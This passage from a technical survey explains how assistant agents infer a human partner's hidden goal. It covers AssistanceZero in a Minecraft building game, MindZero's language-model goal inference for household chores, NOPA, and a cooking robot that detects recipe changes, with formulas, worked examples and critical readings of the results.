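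- a probability for each action the follower could take;
- an estimate of the total future reward;
- a probability for each action the leader might take next;
- for every cell, a probability for each of the ten block types that the finished house might have there.

The last output does the work of a belief about the goal. In principle, the follower should average the reward of an action over every possible house:

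$$\hat{R}(h, a^L, a^F) = \sum_{\theta} R(s, a^L, a^F; \theta)\; \hat{p}(\theta \mid h')$$

Here $h'$ is the history after both players' actions, and $\hat{p}$ is the network's prediction. Placing or breaking a block changes one cell, and its reward depends only on what the finished house has in that cell. The sum over all $10^{400}$ houses, which would be impossible to compute term by term, therefore reduces to a sum over ten block types. The whole belief fits into 1,100 × 10 = 11,000 probabilities, one for each block type in each cell.

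Suppose a stone block is in place, and the network gives probability $p$ to the house having stone there. Breaking the block loses a point if it belongs and gains a point otherwise, so on average it is worth

$$(1-p) - p = 1 - 2p .$$

The follower should break the block if $p$ is below one half, even if it doesn't know whether the house is a cottage or a tower.

Separate probabilities for each cell don't capture how the cells depend on one another. If a roof will be either all wood or all stone, each cell may have a 50% chance of either material, just as it would if the leader tossed a coin for every block. The dependence doesn't affect the average reward of a single action, but it matters when new evidence arrives. After the leader places the first wooden block, the network has to change many cells' probabilities together. *MindZero* (2026) instead has its helper keep an explicit list of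 guessed goals.

### Looking ahead

Before each action in training, AssistanceZero runs 100 short simulations from the current position, using a method called Monte Carlo tree search. In each simulation it repeats these steps:

1. It picks the follower action $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(h,a) + c\,\pi(a \mid h)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(h,b)}}{1+N(h,a)} .$$

2. It draws a leader action from the network's predictions.
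3. It works out the resulting world from the game's rules and estimates the reward.

When a simulation reaches a history the search hasn't reached before, the network estimates the reward still to come. The search then passes that estimate back along the path and updates the averages. In the formula, $Q$ is the average result of an action so far, $N$ is the number of times the search has tried it, $\pi$ is the probability the network initially gives it, and $c$ is a constant. The second term favours actions with high $\pi$ that the search has rarely tried. After the last simulation, the follower mostly chooses the actions the search tried most often.

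The leader's simulated actions also change the predicted house. If she places a block in a simulation, that is evidence that the block belongs there, so the program scores her action using the prediction made after it. The follower's action gives no new evidence about the house, so the program scores it using the earlier prediction.

AssistanceZero's belief changes within the simulation, so it can find that waiting for the leader's next block is worth more than guessing now. The followers designed by Fern and colleagues and by Nguyen and colleagues can't do this. With only 100 simulations and thousands of possible actions, AssistanceZero probably can't look very far ahead.

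### The training loop

The researchers ran 256 copies of the game in parallel. In each round of training, the follower played 64 steps in every copy, and the program stored the results and then adjusted the network on a sample of stored play. It repeated this 500 times, for about 8 million steps of play in total. The quantity it minimised has five parts:

$$
\begin{aligned}
L = {} & \lambda_1\, D(\pi^{\text{search}} \,\|\, \pi) + \lambda_2\,(\hat{V} - G)^2 - \lambda_3 \log \hat{p}(\theta \mid h) \\
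& + \lambda_4\, D(\hat{p} \,\|\, \hat{p}_{\text{old}}) - \lambda_5 \log \hat{p}(a^L \mid h)
\end{aligned}
$$

$D$ measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and each $\lambda$ is a weight. The first term moves the network's choice of actions towards what the search chose. The second corrects the network's estimate $\hat{V}$ of future reward towards the reward $G$ that followed. The third trains the network to predict the house, and the fifth trains it to predict the leader's next action.

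The fourth part keeps the predicted house close to what the network predicted when it first played that step. Without it, the network tended to overfit to the houses it had seen most recently. In a small test, removing it reduced the follower's share of the building from 25% to 18%, though the margins of error overlap. Removing the network's memory left the follower contributing nothing.

A wrong prediction loses no points, as with guessing the colour in the grid game, so the follower can learn from the third part without placing a block. The simulator supplies the true house as the label during training, after which the follower works only from what it sees.

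### Building a leader to practise with

Eight million steps are far too many for human volunteers, so the follower practised with eight simulated leaders of three kinds. Two learned from reward alone, one with PPO and one with AlphaZero. The PPO version roughly follows the noisily rational formula, in which people usually take the better action. Three others learned to imitate five people, who were recorded building houses in 18 episodes. In half of the episodes the person built alone, and in the other half an experienced player helped. The last three used piKL, which runs a tree search towards the true house but starts from the imitating model's probabilities to keep its choices close to human ones.

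The table compares four of the eight models. Prediction error (cross-entropy) measures how badly a model predicts the actions of people building alone. The last column gives the median number of place and break actions simulated leaders needed when working with a follower trained on each model. Without a follower, the median was 241.

| Simulated leader | Prediction error | House built after 10 minutes | Leader actions with the resulting follower |
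|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 99% | 227 |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% | 212 |
| Imitation, all recordings | 1.89 | 41% | 201 |
| piKL, all recordings | 1.98 | 75% | 182 |
| Real people | – | 80% | – |

The reward-trained leaders built much faster than people and predicted them very poorly. An error of 12.23 means the model typically gave a person's actual next action a probability of about 1 in 200,000, compared with roughly 1 in 7 for piKL. The imitators predicted people well, but their small mistakes added up and they built too slowly. piKL came close to people on both measures, and Laidlaw and colleagues chose the version trained on all the recordings for their later experiments.

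The last column somewhat favours the models built from recordings, because six of the eight leaders in the test came from the same recordings. A follower that misreads its partner can also do harm. The PPO leader needed 389 actions alone and more with each of the eight followers, up to 537 with one trained on an imitator.

### Results with simulated leaders

In the main comparison with PPO, the leader was the imitator trained on all the recordings. Each follower helped it build 1,000 houses that had not appeared in training.

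| Follower | House completed | Leader's actions | Share built by follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO with memory | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO without memory | 72.4% | 200 | 2.2% |
| …and rewarded only for its own actions | 74.0% | 200 | 3.5% |
| …and with the block-type term | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| AssistanceZero, search switched off after training | 80.2% | 158 | 27.3% |

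AssistanceZero reduced the leader's work by about a fifth while the pair finished more of the house. The last row shows that it didn't do better only because it had extra computing time before each action during the test. But it also trained for about 8 million steps of play, compared with 5 million for PPO, with up to 100 simulations for each action. The researchers also didn't try giving PPO the predicted house as an input. The results fit their explanation that prediction and action should be learned separately, but don't show how much of the gain came from the separation and how much from the search.

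The second comparison tested AssistanceZero against two followers trained by imitation, all working with the piKL leader. The first learned from 10,000 simulated building episodes to predict a builder's next action without seeing the plan. It then acted on its most confident predictions, much as a code-completion tool does. The second was a version of the first with further training on recordings of the human helper, similar to the step in chatbot training where the model imitates answers written by people. The two imitation followers built 2% and 3% of the house and saved the leader four or five actions out of 245. AssistanceZero built 26% and saved about 66.

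The second imitator had little to learn from because the human helper appeared in only nine episodes, and more recordings might have narrowed the gap. The researchers did not test the next step in chatbot training, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare possible responses. More than half of a follower's actions are movements, so people would often have to judge whether one step left was better than one step up, which is hard.

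### Sixteen people build a house

Sixteen participants then played the leader. Each received a different house from the test set and built it five times, once for practice and then once each alone, with the imitation follower, with AssistanceZero and with an experienced human player. The researchers balanced the order of the last four builds across participants because people get faster at a house they have built before. They didn't tell the participants which partner was which, and no partner had seen the houses.

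On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the helpfulness of AssistanceZero at 3.1 on average, the imitation follower at 1.7 and the human helper at 4.0, with margins of 0.3 to 0.5. They also needed significantly fewer place and break actions with AssistanceZero than alone (p < 0.05 on a one-sided test). The paper shows the size of this reduction only in a chart, without an average, so it is hard to say whether people gained as much as the simulated leaders did.

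The human helper had to infer the house from the same kind of evidence, so the difference between 3.1 and 4.0 shows that a better follower could have given more help based on what the participants did.

### Waiting and taking corrections

Laidlaw and colleagues published videos of three kinds of behaviour that they had not programmed. In one, the follower watches a participant outline the foundation and then digs out the inside. In another, it waits for her to start a roof, then continues building it, which leaves her free to work elsewhere. In the third, the follower has built the stone walls one block too high. She breaks one of the extra blocks, and it helps her remove the rest.

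The scoring explains why a follower might learn to respond this way to a correction. Suppose it gives the top row of the wall a 70% chance of belonging to the house. Breaking a block from that row is then worth 1 − 2 × 0.7 = −0.4 points on average, so the follower leaves the row alone. Now suppose the leader breaks one of the row's blocks, which she would do 20% of the time if the row were wrong and 1% of the time, by accident, if it were right. Bayes' rule lowers the chance that the row belongs to about 10%, and breaking another block from it is now worth about +0.8. The network doesn't do this calculation explicitly, but it practised with leaders that removed wrong blocks and could learn from the true house each time.

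Participants' comments add a little to the video evidence for corrections. Several participants were impressed that the follower removed a number of wrong blocks after they had broken only one or two.

The evidence that the follower holds back while unsure is weaker. The videos show it waiting for an outline or the start of a roof, but the researchers didn't measure how confident it was when it began to build, or how often it waited when it could safely have helped. It is also easy to make a follower that is cautious but not much help. The imitation follower that acted only on confident predictions built 2% of the house.

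The paper also describes the follower as "understanding pragmatic communication", meaning that it infers what people intend to convey by their actions. The digging example may have a simpler explanation, since someone working alone would probably also outline the foundation first. The piKL leader plans as if its partner will do nothing, so planning gives it no reason to choose actions that reveal the house. The leader could have learned to choose such actions only from the recorded sessions with a helper.

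### One house per episode

The program picks one house at the start of each episode and keeps it until the players finish or 1,500 steps have passed. The participants couldn't change the goal either, because they were building from a fixed plan on the screen. When the follower removes the extra row of blocks, it is therefore correcting its own mistake about the house, which has stayed the same.

Nobody has therefore tested how AssistanceZero handles a change of goal. In training, the leader's early actions remained valid evidence of the goal until the episode ended, so the network did not need to learn to discount them. If a participant decided halfway through to build a flat roof instead of a pointed one, the follower might keep adding to the pointed roof. Or it might treat the first blocks she demolished as a correction and adapt quickly. Changing the house partway through some training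 episodes would be an easy way to find out.

In *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025) study goals that change during conversations with language models. They object that existing assistance games fix the goal and the set of possible goals in advance. Even the $10^{400}$ possible houses are a fixed set, since each is an arrangement of ten block types in a grid. In a conversation, a person shopping for a cake may first ask for ingredients, then settle on vanilla for twelve people, and only later mention that it must contain no dairy. In their version, the hidden goal is a collection of goals in plain words that can grow, shrink or change. After each exchange, a language model proposes possible collections, compares them in pairs and drops the unlikely ones.

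In tests on shopping, household and coding tasks, the method matched users' wishes better than methods that kept no explicit track of goals. Most of the users were simulated, and the method isn't guaranteed to find the best action. Because wishes in plain words don't divide neatly into cells, it also has to keep a list of guesses, which AssistanceZero did not need. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) similarly has a robot that shares control with a person consider several possible kinds of help instead of committing to one guess.

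### From Minecraft to language models

The company Gensyn turned the building game into a public demonstration. According to Gensyn's *Introducing BlockAssist*, the program records each episode a player completes and trains an updated follower on the recording. This suggests a way to get labels outside a simulator, since a building shows what its owner wanted once it is finished. The announcement gives no performance figures, and Gensyn no longer actively maintains the program.

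Laidlaw and colleagues hope to train chatbots the same way. Messages would replace building actions, and a written task description that only the user can see would replace the house. One language model would play the user, and another would judge at the end whether the task was done. Because the reward would depend on the whole conversation, the chatbot would have a reason to ask a question before guessing.

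Some later work avoids predicting the goal. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025), a coding assistant learns to write the predictable parts of a program and stop where the person must make a decision. The assistant resembles the cautious imitator in Minecraft, although completing the predictable parts may save a programmer more work than it saves a builder.

The plan for chatbots depends on a convincing simulated user. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) compared language models told to play a user with models trained on what real users wrote. Using a larger model as the simulator produced a better assistant only when the model had been trained on real users' writing. Similarly, in the Minecraft experiments, leaders that used recordings of real people produced better followers than leaders trained on reward alone.

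## MindZero: language models that infer a household partner's goal

AssistanceZero needed every practice episode to be labeled with the true goal, and recordings of people at home would rarely include such labels. *MindZero* trains a language model to infer goals from actions alone. When a small model trained this way guided the helper, both simulated and real people finished household chores about a fifth faster.

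### Late help and wrong help

The researchers measure help by its *speed-up*:

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{T_{\text{alone}}}{T_{\text{together}}} - 1$$

Suppose the mother needs 40 steps to lay the table alone, and the son can take over half of the remaining work whenever he joins in. If he knows the goal from the start, they finish in 20 steps, a speed-up of 100%. If he watches for 30 steps first, they finish in 35, a speed-up of 14%. If he immediately acts on a wrong guess and putting things back adds 10 steps, they finish in 50, a speed-up of −20%. A follower therefore has to act while several goals are still possible, and choose help that won't do much harm if its best guess is wrong.

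### NOPA: propose goals, then reject those that don't fit

In 2023, *NOPA* tackled this problem in simulated apartments, where a leader does chores such as setting a table or filling a fridge. There are 661 possible goals, which differ in the objects, their number and sometimes their destination. A neural network compares the apartment with its starting state and proposes 20 goals. For each one, a planner predicts the leader's next 15 steps. If the leader does something outside the plan for a goal, the program drops that goal. The network proposes 20 new goals when all of them have been dropped or the 15 steps are up.

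The network is fast, but its guesses need checking. Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024) showed why in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, where 100 people guessed what word someone was spelling with lettered blocks. A tower that reads "ink" suggests "pink". If the builder then puts a T on top of the P, "pink" becomes unlikely, because she would have to take the T off to use the P. A program that only completes partial words keeps proposing "pink", since "ink" is still there. In such rounds, people were considerably more accurate than this kind of program, and so was a model that also checked each guess by inverse planning. The version of this model that kept only two guesses at a time matched people's answers best, slightly better than an exact calculation over every word the blocks could spell.

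NOPA's helper then looks for a useful step, such as getting a plate onto the table. It values each possible step $e$ as

$$V(e) = p(e)\,\max\big(n_L(e) - n_F(e),\, 0\big) - n_F(e) - w\,\Delta(e).$$

Here $p(e)$ is the share of the remaining guesses that include the step, and $n_L$ and $n_F$ are the numbers of moves the leader and the follower would need for it. $\Delta$ is how much further the step would take the apartment from its original state, and $w$ is a weight. If the leader would need 40 moves to get a plate onto the kitchen table and the follower 10, the step is worth $30p - 10$, leaving out the last term, so the follower should wait until $p$ passes one third.

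The formula also gives a higher value to help that suits several goals. Suppose the guesses are split evenly between the kitchen table and the coffee table. Putting the plate on the kitchen table has $p = 0.5$ and is worth 5. Handing it to the leader fits every guess, so with the same numbers of moves it is worth 20. The last term gives the follower a reason to return objects that turn out not to be needed.

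NOPA gave a higher speed-up than every alternative tested, including a helper that always acted on the single most likely goal. A helper that knew the true goal reached a speed-up of 129%, and the gap between that and NOPA's result shows how much uncertainty about the goal reduced the speed-up. When ten people took the leader's part, the three helpers they tried ranked in the same order as with a simulated leader.

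MindZero tries to remove two drawbacks of NOPA. NOPA's network learned from simulated episodes whose goals were known, and its planner has to work through many possible futures while the leader waits for help.

### Scoring guesses without knowing the answer

MindZero trains a language model to infer the leader's goal from the leader's actions so far. The model writes a short list of possible goals with a probability for each. During training, a separate scorer then estimates how likely the leader's actions would have been under each goal. This scoring takes a lot of computation, but the model produces the list without it after training.

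Let $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_N$ be the goals on the list and $q_1, \dots, q_N$ their probabilities, which add up to 1. The reward is

$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i \big[\log P(a_{1:t} \mid s_{1:t}, \theta_i) + \log P(\theta_i)\big] - \sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i \log q_i .$$

The first term in the brackets is higher when the goal makes the leader's actions $a_{1:t}$ more likely. The second is higher for goals that are plausible in themselves. The last sum, including its minus sign, is the *entropy* of the probabilities, which is zero when one goal has all the probability and largest when all goals are equally probable. The formula doesn't include the true goal.

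Suppose the list contains breakfast and soup, equally plausible beforehand. The scorer assigns the mother's actions a probability of 0.08 if she is making breakfast and 0.02 if she is making soup. The table leaves out the plausibility term, which would lower every reward by the same amount.

| Probability given to breakfast | How well the goals explain the actions | Entropy | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
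| 1.0 | −2.53 | 0 | −2.53 |
| 0.8 | −2.80 | 0.50 | **−2.30** |
| 0.5 | −3.22 | 0.69 | −2.53 |
| 0.2 | −3.64 | 0.50 | −3.13 |

The reward is highest when breakfast has a probability of 0.8. Bayes' rule gives the same value, because the actions are four times as likely if the goal is breakfast as they are under the alternative. Without the entropy column, the reward would be highest with all the probability on breakfast.

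The reward also pushes the model to find better goals. With the best weights, the reward equals the logarithm of the summed scores, here log(0.08 + 0.02) = −2.30. If the model replaced soup with pancakes, and pancakes explained the actions with a probability of 0.05, the reward would rise to log 0.13 = −2.04. This only works if the goals on the list are different. If the model could list breakfast twice, the reward would be log 0.16 = −1.83, higher than for any list of different goals.

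The training method, group relative policy optimisation, has the model write 32 lists for the same situation. It then makes the lists that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

MindZero used two kinds of scorer. In a simple grid game, a planner estimated the action probabilities, and every goal was equally plausible beforehand. In the household, a much larger language model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, judged both how likely the actions were and how plausible the goals were. The plausibility term prevents unrealistic goals from scoring well just because they fit the actions. For example, a goal of setting the table with every object in the kitchen would make almost any action look purposeful.

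The model needs no labelled goals, but its household prompt helps it by listing five types of chore, eleven kinds of object and five destinations, and by specifying that the person will keep to one chore and one destination throughout.

### Two objects in a grid

The grid game takes place on a 10 × 10 board with walls and eight coloured objects. The leader is a simulated player whose goal is to put two of the objects next to each other, so there are 28 possible pairs. She heads for the nearer object first and makes a random move 15% of the time. The model receives a picture of the board showing her path and outputs two candidate pairs. The helper weights the value of each move by the model's probabilities and tries to fetch the object in the pair that she isn't heading for.

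The researchers trained the 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL, a language model that also reads images. Over 20 test episodes, each run three times, the trained models achieved speed-ups of 23.0% and 24.5%, compared with 1.4% and −0.1% before training. A Qwen model with 235 billion parameters achieved 1.0% and used about five times as much computing as the trained 4-billion-parameter model.

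GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash gave no speed-up. Their guesses changed so often that the follower kept changing direction and never picked up an object before the task ended. Yet Gemini-3-Flash was right 68% of the time when it only had to choose between two answers to a question about the leader's goal. Guessing correctly more often than not doesn't help much if the guess changes before the follower can act on it.

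Some of the gap between MindZero and the untrained models may come from the prompt rather than the training. MindZero's prompt included a hint that the leader always picks up the nearer object first and an instruction to list each pair in that order. The untrained models didn't get this hint.

### Chores in a simulated apartment

The household test uses the same kind of chores as NOPA and the same planner for choosing how to help, so the systems differ only in how they infer the goal. The model lists ten possible goals at each step. Training used just 20 simulated episodes, or 968 moments, and the test used 16 episodes, each run three times. Computation is measured below in trillions of operations.

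| Model inferring the goal | Speed-up | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| Random goal | −2.2% | – |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 2.3% | 213 |
| Qwen3-4B with MindZero | 19.1% | 201 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 1.7% | 656 |
| Llama-3.1-8B with MindZero | 17.4% | 608 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, taught the output format | 2.3% | 244 |
| Llama-3.2-3B with MindZero | 4.3% | 235 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 12.3% | 1,102 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.4% | not public |
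| Gemini-3-Flash | 17.7% | not public |

The trained 4-billion-parameter model did better than the model that had scored its guesses, with less than a fifth of the computation. This is possible because the scorer only has to judge how well an action fits a given goal, whereas a helper has to come up with possible goals and weigh them. That figure excludes training, which needed eight high-end graphics processors, four of them just to run the scorer.

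*Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) helps explain why the small models did so badly without training. Language models of every size tested inferred preferences better than chance when an ordinary program did the probability arithmetic, but only the larger ones did well when they had to work out the final probabilities themselves. MindZero has a small model output those probabilities directly, so the model has to learn to produce them.

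The method failed with the smallest model, Llama-3.2-3B. This model couldn't write its guesses in the required format, so the researchers first trained it on examples from the untrained Llama-3.1-8B. They think it learned the larger model's poor guesses along with the format.

There are other reasons for caution. GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash date from late 2025 and ran without extended reasoning, so newer models may do better. The appendix lists one apartment in both the training and test sets, although the researchers describe the apartments as different. The study did not include a helper that knew the goal, so it is unclear how much of the possible gain the 19% speed-up represents.

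### Keeping several guesses

Retraining Qwen3-4B without parts of the method reduced the speed-up. It fell from 19.1% to 17.0% without the plausibility term, and to 5.2% without the entropy term. When the model could name only one goal, the speed-up fell to 10.3% because the helper committed to a goal before the leader had done much.

Ten guesses without the entropy term did worse than a single guess. The breakfast table example suggests why the extra guesses didn't help. Without the entropy term, the reward is highest when one goal gets all the weight, however slim its lead, so the helper can no longer use the list to judge when to hold back. This doesn't explain why ten guesses did worse than one, and the difference may partly be noise in a test of 16 episodes.

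### Twelve people at a computer

Twelve students at Johns Hopkins University then played the leader. They did four chores from the test set in a simulated apartment, alone and with helpers that used three different models to infer the goal. The table shows the average number of steps.

| Chore | Alone | Untrained Qwen3-4B | MindZero | Gemini-3-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 56 | 51 | 50 |
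| B | 47 | 58 | 44 | 39 |
| C | 47 | 43 | 41 | 44 |
| D | 114 | 119 | 97 | 91 |
| Average speed-up | – | 2.6% | 19.7% | 23.4% |

The untrained model slowed people down on two of the four chores. On chore B, they needed 11 more steps with its help than without it, while MindZero saved them three steps. MindZero sped people up by 19.7% on average, close to the 19.1% it had achieved with simulated leaders, although it had never trained on a real person's actions.

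MindZero and Gemini-3-Flash did not differ significantly (p = 0.24), but this doesn't show that they are equally good, because the test could have detected only a very large difference. It apparently rests on four data points, since the four chore averages are enough to reproduce the reported p-value and margins of error. The result is still useful for anyone who wants a helper that runs on a home computer, because a 4-billion-parameter model can run on one.

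In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals*, Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues (2026) tried inverse planning with a language model that had no special training. A person and a robot arm built a small structure from coloured pieces, and each could see only their own side of the design. For each of four designs the person might have, the model predicted what she would do and compared this with what she had done. Pairs needed 5.2 steps on average, compared with 6.4 when the robot didn't estimate her design. With only five participants, this is weak evidence that the inference helped. Predicting separately for every candidate is practical for four designs but not for hundreds of possible table settings.

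### When the scorer misreads the leader

MindZero's training doesn't compare guesses with the true goal or measure whether the help worked. Everything the model learns about how goals lead to actions comes from the scorer. If the scorer is wrong about how people act on their goals, the reward will be highest for the wrong probabilities, and more training will bring the model closer to them.

Suppose the mother's actions again point to the right meal 80% of the time, and her first one points to breakfast. A scorer built on the assumption that people almost never slip might give breakfast a probability of 0.99. The model then earns the most reward by also giving 0.99, though the correct probability is 0.80. If right help gains one point and wrong help loses thirty, the follower needs a belief above 0.968 to help. At 0.99 it would help immediately and lose 5.2 points on average.

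A scorer can also get the direction of the evidence wrong. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a walker who can see rewards only a few steps ahead and goes to a small one nearby because she hasn't noticed a larger one further off. An observer who assumes she sees the whole map concludes that the larger reward can't be worth much more to her. In the paper's simulations, this kind of mistaken assumption harmed the inference far more than the irrational behaviour itself did.

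Whether a small error in the model of the leader stays small is a separate question. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved that it need not: with continuous actions, there is always some almost undetectable change in a person's behaviour that would throw the inferred reward far off. But the change has to target exactly the actions the observer happened to see. Under a smoothness condition, they also proved that

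$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde{\theta} - \theta\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\; \mathbb{E}\big[D(\pi \,\|\, \tilde{\pi})\big].$$

Here $\theta$ is the set of numbers that describes the person's true reward, and $\tilde{\theta}$ is the observer's estimate. $D$ measures how far the person's real behaviour $\pi$ is from the assumed behaviour $\tilde{\pi}$. The constant $c$ comes from the smoothness condition, which roughly requires that if a person already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding never makes her switch to vanilla. Halving $D$ therefore halves the upper bound on the squared error in $\tilde{\theta}$.

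Hong and colleagues also had ten people steer a simulated spacecraft towards a landing pad whose position the observer had to infer. The pilots misjudged gravity and often crashed before moving far enough sideways. The observer's estimate of the pad's position steadily improved as its model shifted from an ideal pilot to one fitted to these people. The proof doesn't carry over directly to MindZero, because it assumes that the observed actions identify one reward, but a household helper has to act while several goals still fit the actions it has seen.

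Language models seem to misjudge people in the way the breakfast example assumes. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, asked models to predict which of two gambles people would choose. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the choice that pays more on average, but only 0.48 with people's real choices. When the models had to infer someone's preferences from her choices, however, their answers correlated closely with people's answers (0.97 for GPT-4o), because people also assume that others are more rational than they really are. A language model may therefore interpret a leader's actions much as a human helper would, and make similar mistakes.

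That study used models from 2024, and gambling is quite different from fetching plates. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) tested newer models on shopping decisions. Describing a purchase as a treat made all 12 models choose the premium product more often, as it does with people. But the models became both less sensitive to price and more sensitive to quality, as a theory of human choice predicts, in only 26% of the cases analysed. The study looked at what the models chose for themselves, so it is only indirect evidence about how well they judge others.

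*AutoToM* (2025), which uses a language model for inverse planning at test time, can misjudge how likely an action is when several possible goals are similar. MindZero may share this weakness, because its household scorer uses similar prompts and many household goals differ only in small details, such as whether the table needs two plates or three.

A similar problem arises in the gridworld, where MindZero's prompt includes the rule that the leader goes to the nearer object first, and the simulated leader follows it. A person who preferred to fetch the distant object first would break the rule, but neither the prompt nor the simulation indicates to the model that the rule can fail.

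The human study suggests that the method still works for simple chores despite these problems, at least when people mostly walk straight to what they need. People who wander, get distracted or tidy up along the way would be a harder test. MindZero tests the method without the plausibility term, but not with a different planner or language model as the scorer. Training the same model with a scorer built to overestimate how consistent people are, then testing it with real people, would show how much of the scorer's error the model learns.

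## The cooking robot: noticing that the partner has changed recipe

AssistanceZero and MindZero worked with leaders who kept one goal from start to finish. A real cook may start a smoothie, decide she would rather have a parfait, and switch without saying so. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *I've Changed My Mind*, built a cooking robot that looks for such changes and works out which of its partner's earlier actions still count as evidence. In simulated cooking, it identified the new recipe sooner than three other methods, but it needs a complete list of recipes to do so. A September 2026 system for robot arms works without such a list.

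### A change that doesn't show at first

Ghose and colleagues had in mind partners who can't announce a change. Their example is a noisy building site, where rain sends a mason indoors and he switches from laying bricks to putting up drywall. The robot has to notice that he is now reaching for screws. The water and buckets it has already brought are still useful, but he no longer needs more mortar.

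The test takes place in a kitchen with 30 recipes for pasta, stew, salad, oatmeal, smoothies and parfaits. The person and the robot take turns, each doing one action at a time, such as fetching sugar or switching on the blender. The person goes first, and only she knows the recipe.

Many recipes share steps. Every smoothie and every parfait contains yogurt and sugar, so a cook who switches from a smoothie to a parfait may fetch both before she does anything that a smoothie doesn't need. The robot can't detect the change until she does, and by then it may have counted some steps towards the parfait as signs of a smoothie.

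If the robot keeps all its partner's past actions as evidence, it looks for a recipe that includes steps from both dishes, and there may be none. If it discards them all, it also loses the actions that belong to the new dish.

Jain and Argall (2019), in *Recursive Bayesian Human Intent Recognition in Shared-Control Robotics*, observed both kinds of failure with a robot arm. Twelve novices steered the arm with a joystick towards one of several objects, and in one extra trial per task they changed target on the way. A method that used the whole path so far inferred a target quickly, but after a change it was often wrong with high confidence. Another method used only the arm's current distance from each object, and it usually identified the right one only near the end. The same participants also tried to infer the target from recordings of an expert steering the arm, and they too were right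 less of the time when the target changed.

Jain and Argall's own method was the switching form of Bayes' rule, which assumed a 10% chance of a new target at each step. When the target changed, this method's probabilities were significantly more accurate than those of the method that used the whole path (p < 0.01). It became the main alternative to the cooking robot's method.

### Choosing which past actions to keep

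The cooking robot has a bank of action sequences for each recipe. A set of actions *fits* a recipe if one of its sequences contains them all. The robot then works as follows:

1. It keeps up to three candidate histories, each made up of some of the person's past actions.
2. When she acts, it adds the new action to every candidate.
3. If at least one candidate still fits a recipe, it carries on as before. If none does, it concludes that she has switched.
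4. After a switch, it ranks her past actions by *generality*, meaning how commonly they appear across the recipes. It drops the least general ones first until what is left fits a recipe together with her newest action, and repeats the search to find further candidates.

The ranking saves time, because ten past actions already have 1,024 possible subsets.

A kitchen with four recipes is enough to illustrate the method. The ingredients follow the recipe list for a similar kitchen in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026).

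| Action | Berry smoothie | Fruit parfait | Nut chocolate parfait | Fruit oatmeal | Recipes using it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fetch strawberries | yes | yes | – | yes | 3 |
| fetch blueberries | yes | yes | – | yes | 3 |
| fetch sugar | yes | yes | yes | – | 3 |
| fetch oats | – | yes | yes | yes | 3 |
| pour yogurt into glass | – | yes | yes | – | 2 |
| switch on blender | yes | – | – | – | 1 |
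| fetch nuts | – | – | yes | – | 1 |

The person fetches strawberries and switches on the blender, which leaves the berry smoothie as the only possible recipe. Then she pours yogurt into a glass. No recipe includes all three actions, so the robot concludes that she has switched recipes. It drops the blender, the least general of her earlier actions, and keeps the strawberries. Strawberries and yogurt in a glass fit only the fruit parfait, whereas either parfait would be possible if the robot kept only the newest action.

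The switching form of Bayes' rule would not get this far. Suppose each action is equally likely under every recipe that uses it and impossible under the others. Once the blender is on, the robot is certain that she is making the smoothie. Allowing for a switch then gives the other three recipes equal probability, and after she pours the yogurt, each of the two parfaits has a probability of 50%. The rule gives old evidence less weight, but it cannot keep the evidence from the strawberries while discarding the evidence from the blender.

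Whether the robot should treat the strawberries as evidence about the new recipe depends on how people change their minds. A cook with strawberries on the counter is probably more likely to switch to another dish that uses them. In the simulations, however, the person switched from each recipe to each of the 29 others equally often, so an earlier action was evidence about the new recipe only if she had already changed her mind when she took it.

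Some recipe switches never show in the partner's actions. Suppose she has fetched nuts for a fruit nut parfait and then decides to leave them out. Her remaining steps are all part of the old recipe too, so a candidate history in which she never switched still fits, and the robot may well add the nuts.

With this test, the robot can also mistake an error for a change of recipe. If she fetches an avocado while making a smoothie, no recipe fits, and the robot looks for a new goal that includes avocado. Her next correct action probably won't fit that goal, so the robot concludes that she has switched again, and this time it can choose a goal without avocado. It recovers because it re-examines the whole history each time, but it may lose a turn or two.

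### Taking the shared steps

The robot's next task is to choose its own action. For each candidate history $c$, it finds the set of recipes $\Theta(c)$ that still fit. It then gives each possible action $a$ the score

$$A(a) = \sum_{c} \; \sum_{\theta \in \Theta(c)} F_\theta(a),$$

where $F_\theta(a)$ is 1 if the action helps with recipe $\theta$ and 0 otherwise. An action therefore scores highly if it helps with many of the recipes the person may be making.

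Suppose the robot in the example keeps two candidates after the switch. One contains the strawberries and the yogurt in the glass and fits only the fruit parfait. The other contains only the yogurt in the glass and fits both parfaits. Oats and sugar each score 1 + 2 = 3, blueberries 1 + 1 = 2, and nuts 0 + 1 = 1. The robot fetches the oats or the sugar, which she will need for either parfait.

This also helps the robot find out which parfait she is making. Nobody repeats an action in this kitchen, so once it has fetched the oats and sugar, she has to fetch something else. If she fetches blueberries, she is making the fruit parfait, and if she fetches nuts, the other one. Ghose and colleagues call such choices *differentiating actions*.

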